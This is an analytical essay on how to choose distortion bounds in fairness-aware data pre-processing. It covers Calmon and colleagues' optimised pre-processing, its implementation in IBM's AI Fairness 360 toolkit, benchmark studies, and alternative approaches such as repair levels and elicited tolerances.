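For the published paper, Calmon and colleagues trained two standard classifiers on the altered data: logistic regression and random forests (which combine many decision trees). They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. They averaged the results over five splits of the data into training and test sets.

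Their method brought discrimination close to the targets of 0.05 and 0.1 but lowered the AUC on both datasets. The paper plots the results without listing the values. The plot scales imply that logistic regression lost at most about 0.04 on the reoffending data and 0.06 on the income data, and that random forests lost at most about 0.06 and 0.08. The abstract describes the loss as small. That is debatable for the reoffending data, where the best models originally scored only a little over 0.7, so a loss of 0.04 would remove almost a fifth of their advantage over guessing.

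Part of the loss arises because the classifiers learn from altered outcomes but are tested against the original ones. If the rule relabels a third of the reoffenders in a group as non-reoffenders and the model learns to reproduce that change, the test counts the resulting predictions as errors. Whether they really are errors depends on whether the original outcomes can be trusted, which AUC doesn't measure.

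Calmon and colleagues compared their method with learned fair representations, which Richard Zemel and colleagues proposed in 2013. That method replaces each person's features with an intermediate representation and uses weights to balance group fairness, individual fairness and accuracy. No code was available, so Calmon and colleagues wrote their own implementation and used the recommended weights of 50 for group fairness, 0.01 for individual fairness and 1 for accuracy.

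On the reoffending data, this older method also reduced discrimination, and it lost less accuracy than optimised pre-processing did. On the income data, it reduced discrimination only slightly with the recommended weights. Other weights reduced discrimination more but lowered accuracy so much that the results fell below the range of the plot. The authors did not claim that optimised pre-processing outperformed the older method, because adjusting the parameters of either one changes the balance between discrimination and accuracy.

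The 2017 paper offers a possible explanation for the result on reoffending. The older method, learned fair representations, can search freely among representations, while the paper's own method has to keep the original categories and obey the distortion constraint. If this is right, the extra loss of accuracy comes from limiting changes to individual records. The experiment can't confirm it, because the paper doesn't report how far the older method moved each individual on any measure common to both methods.

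The authors' suggestion that a looser bound could recover accuracy is also plausible. But the published experiments used one set of bounds per dataset, so they provide no estimate of how much accuracy a given increase in c would recover.

### What the reviewers asked for

The conference published the four anonymous reviews of the paper by Calmon and colleagues, and together the reviewers raised most of these difficulties. One reviewer objected to the number of settings and called the distortion measure "a potentially high dimensional calibration problem". The same reviewer saw tailoring the measure to each application as both a strength and a limitation, and asked whether there were "any guidelines or default choices" or other work on the question. The reviewer also wanted the paper to acknowledge that tuning could dramatically change the meaning of fairness.

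Another reviewer thought that defining a new measure for every dataset sounded difficult and asked how sensitive the results were to those choices. This reviewer had two further worries about the bound:

- Because it limits only the average, a few people could undergo extreme changes. An excellent loan applicant might, with low probability, have their features shifted drastically.
- If no solution exists, the practitioner has to relax the thresholds and try again, which the reviewer called "non-ideal". The reviewer wondered whether a dataset that needs too much distortion to become fair tells the practitioner something about the data.

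A large c is needed for the reoffending data because the gap in the recorded rates is large. An implementer could raise the bound, but could equally ask whether the records are fit for the purpose or whether another method should deal with the gap.

Of the remaining two reviewers, one found the penalty of 10,000 reasonable but not thoroughly explained. The other saw no evidence that the method ensured individual fairness and asked how it compared with learned fair representations in that respect. The reviewer who had asked about sensitivity also considered the losses in AUC significant, noting that they were much larger than the difference between the two types of classifier. That reviewer doubted that the method was practical.

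Several passages in the final text by Calmon and colleagues look like replies to reviewers. They warn in one sentence that the distortion constraints may make the problem infeasible, and refer to the supplement for an illustration. They also report running times and include the caution about low rates, two points that one reviewer had raised. They stress that they did not select the distortion values to optimise their results, and that the practitioner should guide the choice.

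The paper gives no guidelines or defaults for c, and its main text reports no test of how different costs or bounds affect the results. It also doesn't give conditions under which a solution exists, although a reviewer had suggested them. The experiments deal with rare extreme changes better than the discussion does. The penalty of 10,000 makes prohibited jumps extremely rare, and the income settings rule out the largest changes completely. An implementer could copy that approach, but the paper doesn't present it as general advice. The approach also wouldn't prevent a move between adjacent categories that matters a great deal to the person concerned.

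### Later versions and the role of the practitioner

In a 2018 note on their released software, Calmon and colleagues explain that the practitioner can set the costs "based on the application" and choose the discrimination parameter. The program checks whether the problem has a solution before continuing. This is a practical answer to the complaint about infeasibility because users learn early if their settings conflict, though the note gives no advice on which ones to change.

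*Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (Calmon, Wei and colleagues, 2018) extended the work for a signal-processing journal. Its abstract describes the theory in more detail, including the effect of limited samples and a connection between discrimination and estimation, but doesn't mention a procedure for choosing the bound.

The preprint already contained a version of the estimation result, which helps with ε, the tolerance for gaps between groups. If someone who sees only the outcomes can correctly guess people's protected attribute more than 1 + ε times as often as by always naming the largest group, then at least one group's outcome rate must differ from any common target rate by more than ε. An implementer can therefore use an ordinary prediction test to detect a gap that exceeds the tolerance. The result concerns outcomes across groups, so an implementer can't use it to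 decide how much change to a single record is too much.

Across these versions, Calmon and colleagues maintain that the practitioner should choose. This is reasonable for researchers demonstrating a general method, since they can't know what a change of age category means to a court or a bank. But it leaves open who the practitioner is. For a courtroom risk score, it could be the company that sells the software, the court that buys it or the agency that supplies the records. In the preprint, they declined to comment on the social considerations of altering criminal records, yet they had already settled some of these in their cost table, including the relative cost of erasing an offence and adding one to a person's record.

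## IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit: demonstration values reused on other data

Practitioners don't have to program optimised pre-processing themselves, because IBM included it in AI Fairness 360, a free Python toolkit. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) wrote in *AI Fairness 360* that one aim of the toolkit was to help move research algorithms into industrial use. Two of them had helped to develop optimised pre-processing.

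### Four settings and no defaults

The user has to supply:

1. a distortion function, which contains the cost table
2. a list of distortion thresholds
3. a list of probabilities, one for each threshold
4. the discrimination tolerance, ε.

For each threshold, the program limits the probability that a record's distortion will exceed it, as Calmon and colleagues did for their income data. The names in the code are easy to misread because "clist" contains the thresholds, while the probabilities in "dlist" correspond to the bound c.

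The method's documentation page, AI Fairness 360's *aif360.algorithms.preprocessing.OptimPreproc*, describes all four settings only as "Options for optimization to estimate the transformation". It doesn't list them, recommend values or explain how to work them out, though it cites the 2017 paper and links to its authors' code. IBM's source code has no default values and stops with an error if a setting is missing, so users have to supply every value themselves. Lale, another Python library that offers the method, leaves the options empty and labels its version "Work-in-progress, not covered in successful test yet".

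The user can also name a privileged and an unprivileged group, but this method ignores them and tries to equalise outcomes across every combination of protected attributes in the data. The program prints a warning about this, but someone who read only the script could wrongly conclude that the implementer had chosen which groups to compare.

Before making any of these decisions, users have to decide how to group numeric attributes into categories. In their 2018 software note, Calmon and colleagues tell them to use a fairly small number. If a lender puts all incomes between $30,000 and $60,000 into one category, it discards the differences among them, so the distortion function can't penalize changes within that range. The width of the categories therefore affects how much a record may change.

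The toolkit's web demonstration leaves out the bound. Users choose a dataset and a method, and the service does the rest. Bellamy and colleagues explain that an earlier design with more options overwhelmed even people familiar with AI, because it required choices they were not yet equipped to make. The simpler design is sensible for a demonstration, but a visitor can run optimised pre-processing without learning that it has a bound.

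### The German credit tutorial

An early tutorial for AI Fairness 360 applies the method to German credit records, with age as the protected attribute. It uses 70% of the 1,000 records for training and sets ε at 0.01, much stricter than the 0.05 and 0.1 of the published experiments. The thresholds are 0.99, 1.99 and 2.99. If the costs are whole numbers, the limits are:

| Distortion of a record | Highest probability |
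|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0.1 |
| 2 or more | 0.05 |
| 3 or more | 0 |

Calmon and colleagues had chosen these probabilities for US income data, where the first one limited reductions in a person's recorded income. The outcome in the German data is good or bad credit, so the same 0.1 must limit something else. The tutorial doesn't show what, because it imports a ready-made distortion function without displaying the penalties it assigns to changes in the data. It says only that the algorithm "requires some tuning parameters".

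The alteration moved the older group's rate of good credit from 12.1 percentage points above the younger group's to 1.8 points below it. The tutorial calls this very effective but does not discuss two things in its output that a lender would want to understand.

First, the result misses the target. About 30% of people in the dataset have bad credit, so with ε = 0.01 the two groups' rates should differ by at most about 0.3 percentage points. But this limit applies to the rule's probabilities, and the outcomes of a single random draw can exceed it. In a group of 130 people, for example, one changed outcome moves the rate by almost 0.8 points.

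Second, the program reports that its objective "converged to 0.000000". The objective is Δ, the change in the dataset as a whole, so the rule left the overall share of good credit unchanged. It could narrow the gap only by raising the younger group's rate and lowering the older group's. Some older people with good credit therefore had a chance of being given bad credit in the altered data, which the tutorial doesn't mention.

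The tutorial's text also misstates two results. It gives the original gap as 19.4%, directly beneath printed output showing 12.1 points, and the final difference as 0.18250, ten times the correct value. The 19.4% may be left over from an earlier run, because the tutorial splits the data at random without setting a seed, the number that makes a random sequence repeatable.

A later version of the AI Fairness 360 tutorial fixes the seed and replaces optimised pre-processing with reweighing, an older method that leaves every record unchanged but gives some records more weight than others in training. Reweighing needs no distortion function, bound or random draw, and in the tutorial it reduces a gap of 17.0 points to exactly zero. Optimised pre-processing is still in the toolkit, and a book version of the tutorial, O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Python Tutorial*, applies it to the US income data with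 race as the protected attribute.

The starting gap is 12.1 points in one online version and 17.0 in the other, although each uses 700 of the same 1,000 people. In a University of Edinburgh course exercise on these data, students turn off the random shuffling so that they all get the same gap, 11.8 points.

### Random draws and the seed

The seed for the rule's random draws is optional. Without one, a lender that runs the same script twice on the same data will alter different people's records, and nobody can later reproduce the changes to a particular person's record.

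Storing the seed helps, but the draws in IBM's code follow the order of the rows, so deleting one record near the top can change the result for everyone below it. The code also restarts the random sequence from the seed each time the lender calls it. If a lender processes applicants one at a time with the same seed, every applicant gets the same random number. A rule that should alter 5% of applicants of a certain kind then alters either all of them or none. Identical applicants get identical treatment, which some people would prefer, but the lender no longer keeps to the 5% rate. The lender could avoid this by using a new seed for each applicant and storing it with the application.

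The code appears to have a more serious problem with new applicants. Their outcomes are unknown, so the program builds a second table of probabilities that leaves outcomes out. According to the published formula, it should add up the frequencies for both outcomes and then divide each row by its total. Before dividing the rows, the code also divides each column by its total. If the table contains joint frequencies, as the rest of the calculation suggests, this extra step favours replacements that are rare in the altered data.

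Suppose the rule leaves 95% of one kind of record unchanged and turns 5% into another kind, and the two kinds make up 20% and 2% of the altered data. The extra step divides each probability by that kind's share of the altered data, which gives weights of 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 and 0.05/0.02 = 2.5. The chance of alteration rises from 5% to 2.5/7.25, or about 34%. The documentation page doesn't mention this step. A lender that relies on the bound to protect new applicants should compare the program's second table with the formula before using the table.

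### What an auditor would need

Bellamy and colleagues built simple provenance tracking into the toolkit. Each altered dataset links to its previous state and includes details of the method that produced it. AI Fairness 360's *Source code for aif360.algorithms.transformer* shows what these details include.

| Item | Does the toolkit attach it to the altered dataset? |
|---|---|
| Cost table | Only a reference to the distortion function |
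| Thresholds, probabilities and ε | Yes |
| Seed | Yes, if the user set one |
| Dataset before alteration | Yes |
| Dataset from which the program found the rule | Only if it is the same dataset |
| Table of alteration probabilities | No |
| Software version | No |

This is a good start, and better than the tutorial suggests. But the details are stored in an object in the program's memory, so a lender that saves only the altered records as a plain table loses them. A reference to a distortion function is also useless if someone has since edited the function.

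The definition of the privileged age group in the German data depends on the version of AI Fairness 360. In one version, the group starts at age 25. In the latest documentation for *aif360.datasets.GermanDataset*, it includes only people over 25. Every 25-year-old in the data therefore changes group between versions, which alters the gap that the method is supposed to close.

If both datasets are in the same row order, an auditor can see which records changed even without the seed. With the seed, the auditor can also prove that the random draw made the changes, not someone editing records by hand. The lender could still have tried several seeds and kept the one with the most convenient result, so a careful auditor would also ask when the lender chose the seed.

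If the seed is missing, the auditor can still compare the share of altered records with the permitted probability, but this test is weak for small groups. Suppose the limit is 5% and a group has 40 records. Even a rule within the limit can alter five or more of them, at least 12.5%, in about one run in twenty.

### Comparisons that kept the settings fixed

In 2018, Bellamy and colleagues also used the toolkit to compare optimised pre-processing with other methods on the income, German credit and reoffending data, averaging over 25 random splits of each. Optimised pre-processing narrowed the gaps in all three datasets, but least in the German data. Bellamy and colleagues suggested that the small number of records might be responsible, which fits a warning by Calmon and colleagues that the method's guarantees can weaken when the sample is small. The settings could equally be responsible, but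 Bellamy and colleagues don't report the costs, probabilities or ε they used, or give results for different bounds.

They found a good improvement in fairness, without much loss of accuracy, on the income data with race as the protected attribute. Their results on the reoffending data were more mixed, and they singled out two other methods as good choices.

*Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) repairs data without a cost table. The user decides which attributes may legitimately carry influence from the protected attribute to the outcome. In university admissions, for instance, an applicant's choice of department might qualify even though it is correlated with sex. The system then inserts or deletes as few records as possible to remove all other influence. On the income and reoffending data, it outperformed existing pre-processing methods, even on fairness measures it wasn't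 designed for. One version removed almost half of the discrimination in the income data and lowered accuracy by only 1%. The user's choice of attributes is still contestable, but a lender could explain it to an applicant in words.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made a much larger comparison in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*. They tested 17 methods with seven types of model on eight tasks, each a combination of a dataset and a protected attribute, and repeated every test 50 times. Optimised pre-processing was one of only seven methods that significantly improved fairness in more than half of the cases.

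They also asked which method offered the best trade-off between fairness and performance. Their crude baseline replaced some randomly chosen predictions of a model with the most common outcome. For each task, they counted the combinations of model and measures in which each method came first or tied for first.

| Task | Combinations in which optimised pre-processing came first |
|---|---|
| Reoffending, sex | 77% |
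| Reoffending, race | 48% |
| Income, sex | 0% |
| Income, race | 0% |
| German credit, sex | 0% |
| German credit, age | 0% |
| Overall | 20% |

The method's fourth place overall therefore comes entirely from one dataset. This is almost the reverse of 2018, when the method looked good on the income data and less so on the reoffending data. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because a method can do well without ever coming first, and they used different models and measures. They may also have used different distortion bounds, but readers can't check, because Chen and colleagues don't report their settings either. They also didn't vary them.

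The researchers did vary the settings of some other methods. The 17 entries cover 12 methods, three of which appear in two or three versions because the toolkit offers a choice of fairness measure to guide them. Optimised pre-processing appears only once, though it has more settings than any of those three. It is also missing from two of the eight tasks because the toolkit doesn't support it for the bank-marketing and medical datasets. The method itself could handle other data, so presumably the toolkit has no ready-made distortion function for those two datasets, and the researchers presumably used the supplied functions for the other six tasks.

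A good result in such a benchmark shows that the method can work at least that well with some setting, but a poor result is much weaker evidence about the method, because another bound might have done better. In the invented lending example, testing only one bound would not have revealed that forty people's loans could depend on the choice of bound. The 0% figures for income and German credit are best read as results for one unknown configuration.

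A benchmark that varies c but scores only group gaps and accuracy will tend to favour the loosest bound. Chen and colleagues used 15 measures, all of model performance or group fairness, and none would have detected the harm of altering someone's record more heavily. A useful test would report, for each value of c, whether a solution exists, how large the remaining group gap is, how accurate the model is, and how far individual records moved. The toolkit can already calculate the last of these as a total, average or maximum distance between original and altered records, but the credit tutorial doesn't use these measures.

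### What the 2025 information sheets record

In 2025, Defrance and colleagues examined the online documentation of 20 methods before proposing their BiMi sheets as a standard format. They found that the documentation for optimised pre-processing in AI Fairness 360 described the general approach, the stage at which the method intervenes, its notion of fairness and its technical constraints. It did not state which types of dataset the method suits, which combinations of protected attributes it can handle or whether it guarantees fairness. The finding about protected attributes is a little harsh, because the documentation does say that the method covers all combinations of groups in the dataset.

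They also report that researchers have recently judged the income, reoffending and German credit datasets unsuitable for benchmarking methods of this kind. Both Bellamy and colleagues and Chen and colleagues tested optimised pre-processing on these three datasets.

A BiMi sheet would fill most of the gaps they found. It has fields for the software version, the compatible data, the permitted protected attributes, the type of guarantee and the datasets used in tests. The version field would have helped with the 25-year-olds. Information about parameters goes into free text, where an author could explain what c does and how to choose it. The template has no separate field for the parameter values used in a test, so a sheet could repeat a benchmark result without them. Each sheet describes one version of a method, not one organisation's use of it, so a lender could consult a complete sheet and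 still have no record of its own bound, who chose it or why.

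## Three attempts to choose the amount of change on principle

A lender can record why it chose a bound only if it had a reason. Researchers on related methods have tried three ways of setting the amount of change that depend less on the implementer's personal preference. One expresses the change as a fraction of a full repair, another computes the smallest change that meets a fairness target, and the third asks people what differences they would accept. Nobody developed these to set c, so an implementer would have to translate the results into a value for c.

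### A repair level between 0 and 1

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) proposed a method that alters numerical features but not outcomes. A full repair gives every group the same distribution of a feature. The method finds each person's percentile within their own group, then replaces their value with the median of the groups' values at that percentile. The feature no longer reveals anyone's group, but people keep their rank within their group.

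The paper illustrates this with invented test scores. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The common distribution has an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A man who scored 500 and a woman who scored 750 are each two standard deviations above their group's average, so both scores become 625.

Partial repair moves each value only part of the way. The repair level λ sets the fraction:

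repaired value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × fully repaired value

With λ = 0.5, the man's score becomes 562.5 and the woman's 687.5, so the gap shrinks from 250 points to 125. Feldman and colleagues proved that each group's distribution moves exactly λ times as far as it would in a full repair. This makes λ easier to interpret than c, because 0.5 means half of a full repair on any dataset and nobody has to write a cost table.

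But a given λ doesn't limit everyone's change to the same number of points. At λ = 0.5, the man who scored 500 gains 62.5 points, while a man with the average score of 400 gains 37.5. A distortion bound of 40 points would allow the smaller change and prohibit the larger one. Repair can also give different scores to people who started with the same one. A woman who scored 500 falls to 437.5 under full repair, while the man with the same score rises to 625.

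A later paper, *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018), recommends a random version. Each record receives the full repair with probability λ and otherwise stays as it was. At λ = 0.5, the man who scored 500 either keeps his score or has it raised to 625. His average change is again 62.5 points, so both versions satisfy the same bounds on average distortion, although he would experience them very differently. The random version makes the loss of accuracy easy to predict. For a fixed classifier, the error rate is a weighted average of its error rates on the original and fully repaired data, so every increase of 0.1 in λ changes it by the same amount.

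### How disparity and accuracy change with the repair level

Feldman and colleagues tested λ in steps of 0.1 on the income data, the German credit data and results from a firefighters' promotion exam. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average of the error rates for the two outcomes, so guessing scores 50%. In all three datasets, decisions based on the original features failed the four-fifths rule, and enough repair made them comply.

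The loss of accuracy varied widely. Full repair lowered accuracy from about 74% to 72% on the income data, but from about 72% to 50%, no better than guessing, on the German credit data. Repairing the income data for both race and sex lowered accuracy about as much as repairing it for whichever of the two caused the larger drop alone. Some partial repairs gave the minority group a higher rate of good outcomes than the majority, and the paper counts those results as unfair to the majority.

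The researchers published the whole curve and did not recommend a value of λ. An implementer could choose the smallest λ that passes the four-fifths rule, but the justification would then come from that rule, not from the repair scale.

Later researchers developed the method using optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total change. Zhou and Mareček (2023), in *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants*, describe moving the groups to their barycentre, a kind of average distribution, as the least distorting approach. *Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024) also seeks the smallest repair that removes a feature's dependence on the protected attribute. These results help an implementer who has already decided to remove the dependence completely, but not one who is still deciding how much of it to remove.

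*Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware data Repair using Optimal Transport* (2024) comes closer to that question by measuring "data damage". Giving everybody identical features would be perfectly fair but would destroy all predictive information, so the paper reports damage alongside the remaining unfairness. It calculates damage as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each group's original and repaired distributions, averaged over the groups and weighted by their size. The bound c is better than this measure at detecting two problems. Heavy damage to a small group barely changes the average, and two people in the same group could swap records without adding to the damage, because the group's distribution would stay the same.

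The usual calculation matches records within a sample, so it gives no repaired value for a new applicant outside that sample. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) extends full repair to new inputs. Zhou and Mareček address cases where the implementer does not know anyone's protected attribute. Their method needs only each group's overall distribution of features, for example from a census, and applies a single map to everyone, so the man and woman who both scored 500 would go through the same transformation.

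A lender could borrow the idea of λ by stating c as a fraction of the smallest bound that allows full parity. In the lending example, the four-fifths rule required a bound of 2/15 and full parity required 1/3, so the fraction is 0.4. Unlike c itself, this fraction doesn't change if someone doubles every penalty in the cost table, so outsiders could compare it across lenders. But the developer would still decide that 0.4 is acceptable, probably by looking at a curve that shows group gaps and accuracy but nothing about individuals.

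### Similar scores, different people

Two settings can look equally good on such a curve and still affect different people. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, trained models on five datasets using several methods of reducing bias, and tuned them to similar accuracy and fairness. For each model, they listed the people whose prediction differed from that of the original, biased model. They measured the overlap between the lists by dividing the number of people on every list by the number on at least one.

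This overlap was below 9% on every dataset, and below 2% on the credit data for the methods that aim at equal outcome rates. The measure is strict, because one unusual method can bring the overlap close to zero even if all the others agree. The models can also differ in how many people they accept. In the paper's example, one model achieves equality by refusing a man and another by accepting a woman, so their overall acceptance rates are one third and two thirds respectively.

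A second test by Krco and colleagues is more worrying for anyone who has to justify a single setting. They ran each method ten times and counted the people whose prediction changed in every run. These are some of the results on the income data:

| Method | Predictions changed in an average run | Predictions changed in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned fair representations (alters features) | 11.7% | 2.4% |
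| Adversarial training (alters the training process) | 11.6% | 4.2% |
| Reject-option classification (alters uncertain predictions) | 11.2% | 11.2% |

Reject-option classification uses no randomness, so it affects the same people each time. With learned fair representations, whether a particular person benefits or loses depends largely on the run. The test did not cover optimised pre-processing, but that method also relies on random draws.

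However, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found much less disagreement. Singh and Castillo used records of about 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons to build alternatives to RisCanvi, the risk assessment tool those prisons have used since 2009. They produced 78 simple scoring systems with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. On average, two systems agreed on 91% of people, and nearly 70% of people received the same prediction from all 78. Most of the remaining people were close to the threshold.

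The difference between the studies may come from how much the models had in common. Krco and colleagues compared fundamentally different methods, whereas Singh and Castillo compared models of one type. All 78 systems also had to lower a person's score if that person made progress in rehabilitation, and Singh and Castillo suggest that such requirements may have increased the agreement. If so, an implementer can make individual outcomes less arbitrary by adding requirements that it can defend on their own merits.

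For the remaining 30%, Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the 78 systems produces, citing the legal principle that doubt should benefit the accused. Compared with scoring systems trained without the search for smaller gaps, this policy reduced the share of non-reoffenders classed as high-risk from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders classed as low-risk from 17% to 31%.

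A lender could do something similar by running optimised pre-processing with several defensible bounds and approving an applicant if any of the resulting models would. The forty high savers in the lending example could then get their loans without the lender choosing a single c. Someone would still have to decide which bounds are defensible. The argument is also weaker for credit, because a loan that someone can't repay may harm them, while a lower risk score rarely harms a prisoner.

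### The smallest change that meets the target

An implementer could instead fix the tolerance ε and then set c to the lowest value that allows a solution. Nobody could then object that the lender had altered records more than its target required. In the lending example, this choice also broke the tie between high savers and low savers.

Khodadadian and colleagues provide the theory for a related problem in which the classifier already exists and only its inputs can change. An implementer can choose a level of discrimination and use their trade-off curve to find the smallest distortion limit that achieves it. With a suitable measure of discrimination, the calculation is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

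They also show how to derive a cost table instead of inventing one. The implementer only has to say how bad each kind of prediction error is. The cost of replacing record x with record x̃ is then

Σ (probability of outcome y for people with record x) × (probability that the classifier predicts ŷ from x̃) × (cost of predicting ŷ when the truth is y)

where the sum runs over all combinations of y and ŷ. A lender would need just two judgements, the cost of refusing someone who would have repaid and the cost of approving someone who defaults. This is far simpler than deciding whether a false prior conviction is worse than a false age.

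But these costs protect the accuracy of predictions, not of records. If two very different records lead to the same prediction, replacing one with the other has no higher cost than leaving it alone, however false the new record is. A false record can even have a lower cost than the true one if it leads to a better prediction, and Khodadadian and colleagues point out that altering the inputs can make a poor classifier more accurate. A limit on these costs therefore does little for a person who wants their record to be correct.

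The smallest limit also depends on whether the alteration may use the protected attribute. If it may, the lowest discrimination attainable at a given distortion is the same or lower. A lender that may not use the attribute could therefore need a larger limit to reach the same target.

Other researchers count changed decisions instead of changed records. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) analyses how far a given number of changed predictions can raise the ratio of two groups' acceptance rates, and defines a "switching point" as the number needed to bring the ratio to about 1. The analysis leaves out the effect on accuracy. *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (2024) presents a method that rescales an existing model's predictions while changing as few of them as possible, and says that fairness research rarely makes this aim explicit. A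 limit on changed decisions may mean more to applicants than a limit on changed records, because relabelling four past applicants in the lending example could change the outcome for forty new ones.

The main weakness of choosing the smallest feasible c is that the individual gets no independent protection, because the bound follows from ε and the size of the original gap. If the lender had approved 10% of group B instead of 40%, meeting the four-fifths rule would require a bound of about 0.42 instead of 0.13, and nothing in the procedure would stop the lender from using it. Because c always rises to whatever level ε requires, the lender also loses a useful warning. If c were fixed and the problem had no solution, the lender would learn that its data might be unfit for the purpose, as one of the conference reviewers suggested in 2017.

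The only judgement left is then the choice of ε, and small changes in a fairness target can have large side effects. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained models on the income data to withstand small malicious changes to the inputs and limited the gap between men's and women's average scores. As they tightened the limit in four steps, the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions from a small neural network under attack fell from 14.8 percentage points to 2.9, and the network's accuracy, averaged over the two outcomes, fell from 73% to 67%. Logistic regression's accuracy fell by almost 12 points.

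The limit also reversed which group was at a disadvantage on another measure. Without it, the neural network's rate of correctly identifying high earners was 9.9 points higher for men than for women. At the middle setting, the rate was 9.8 points higher for women. Rivas and Frank proved that two groups can have equal rates of positive predictions while their true positive rates differ by any amount. An implementer who derives c from a single fairness measure therefore overlooks these effects twice, when choosing ε and when choosing the bound.

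### When a small move changes the best choice

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection*, study another problem with setting a tolerance close to a limit. They consider an organisation that uses simulations or pilots to choose the best-performing fair service policy, such as a rule for which hospital patients to treat first. A policy counts as fair if the groups' outcomes differ by no more than a tolerance κ.

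Suppose the hospital's best policy leaves a ten-minute difference in average waits, and a slightly worse policy leaves a difference of four minutes. The hospital should choose the best policy if κ is just above ten minutes and the other if κ is just below. Liu and colleagues call such a value a critical tolerance, κ₀. Near it, the hospital needs very precise estimates to tell which side it is on. For a given level of confidence, the amount of data required grows in proportion to

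1 / (κ − κ₀)²

Halving the distance to the critical value therefore quadruples the data required. The amount also depends on which outcome the hospital compares. If waits follow a normal distribution, the paper's formula implies that checking for a gap at the 95th percentile takes about 4.5 times as much data as checking for the same gap in the average.

The theorem concerns a choice among a fixed set of service policies, so it doesn't apply directly to altering data. But the bound c also has critical values. In the lending example, one is 0.2, the lowest bound at which B's high savers can reach the model's cut-off. Another is the smallest feasible bound, which the lender has to estimate from past decisions. With 100 applicants per group, chance variation in the two approval rates gives that estimate a standard error of about 0.10, nearly as large as the estimate of 0.13. With 10,000 applicants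 per group, the standard error falls to about 0.01.

So a small lender that sets c at the calculated minimum relies on a number that its data can't determine. It could add a safety margin, but its size would be another judgement, and any slack would again let the solver choose among equally good solutions.

Liu and colleagues recommend choosing the fairness measure, the tolerance and the amount of data together. If the data are insufficient, an organisation can collect more, change the tolerance or consider another suitable measure. Collecting more data is easy to defend, but loosening the tolerance is harder to justify to an applicant, because the standard would then depend on how much data the lender had chosen to collect.

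### Asking people what they would tolerate

Individual fairness requires a measure of how similar two people are. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, who formalized the idea in 2012, assumed that such a measure existed. Few people could write one down as a formula, but many can judge whether two cases deserve similar treatment. With enough of these judgments, a researcher can fit a distance function that reproduces most of them.

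*Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) separates this question from how large a difference in treatment people would accept between two similar cases. Answers to the first question determine which pairs to protect, and answers to the second set a tolerance for each protected pair. If two people are within a distance of 1, a model's scores for them may differ by at most that pair's tolerance.

Shah then calculates the smallest adjustment that brings a model's scores within the tolerances, measured by the largest change to anyone's score. Suppose a protected pair has scores of 0 and 0.4, and the tolerance is 0.1. Moving the scores to 0.15 and 0.25 changes each by 0.15. The tolerances determine the amount of change, so nobody chooses it directly, and the lender can point to the people who supplied the tolerances.

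With more people, the constraints form chains, and uncertainty about the standard becomes more damaging. In one of Shah's examples, four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and an old standard allows a gap of 1/3 between neighbours. A new standard halves the permitted gap for either the two outer pairs or the middle pair, but the implementer doesn't yet know which.

| What the adjusted scores must satisfy | Largest change to anyone's score |
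|---|---|
| Either version of the new standard alone | 1/12 |
| The old standard and the new one for the outer pairs | 1/6 |
| Both versions of the new standard | 1/4 |

Shah proves that, for a pool of n people, keeping an old standard can multiply the necessary change by up to n/2, rounded down. Committing to an adjustment before knowing which new standard applies can multiply it by up to n − 1. These extremes require very small tolerances. If every tolerance is at least 0.1, the second factor can't exceed 9, however large the pool.

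Asking more questions can therefore reduce how much the scores have to move, but getting close to the smallest possible change can take many answers. In one family of artificial cases, questions about similarity are enough to get within twice the smallest change, and the number of answers needed doesn't grow with the size of the pool. Getting within a small fraction α of the smallest change also requires answers about tolerance, and their number grows in proportion to n²/α².

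### What the respondents said

Shah tested the approach on the COMPAS reoffending records. For the question about similarity, ten people judged 500 pairs of African-American defendants, and ten judged 500 pairs of white defendants, from profile cards that omitted race. Agreement was moderate, at 0.55 and 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Shah then recruited thirty Black and thirty white respondents online. Each saw 200 pairs of similar defendants with their predicted risks and said whether the difference in risk was acceptable. For each respondent, Shah calculated the gap at which a fitted curve predicts they would accept half the time, and a stricter cut-off below which they accepted at least 90% of the gaps.

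| | Black respondents | White respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Median tolerance, half-acceptance point | 0.039 | 0.063 |
| Median tolerance, 90% cut-off | 0.035 | 0.060 |
| Range of the middle half of respondents, 90% cut-off | 0.020 to 0.100 | 0.035 to 0.178 |
| Share of all gaps accepted | 42% | 50% |

The medians suggest that the Black respondents were stricter, but the study doesn't establish a difference between the populations, because the 95% interval for the difference in cut-offs includes zero. The disagreement within each panel is more striking, since even in the middle half of respondents, the most tolerant accepted gaps about five times as large as the strictest did. If a lender adopts the median, about half the panel will consider the standard too loose, so choosing the median is itself a decision that the panel hasn't made.

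Shah also trained models with different tolerances. Reducing them from 0.10 for both groups to the half-acceptance medians lowered the rate of violations from 22% to 3%, while accuracy fell only from 68.1% to 67.2%. But shrinking every score to a tenth of its distance from 0.5 was an easier way to comply. It removed all the observed violations without changing any decision at a cut-off of 0.5, so people who had received unfavourable decisions gained nothing. It also made the scores much less informative as probabilities. A tolerance for differences in scores therefore also needs a rule about decisions.

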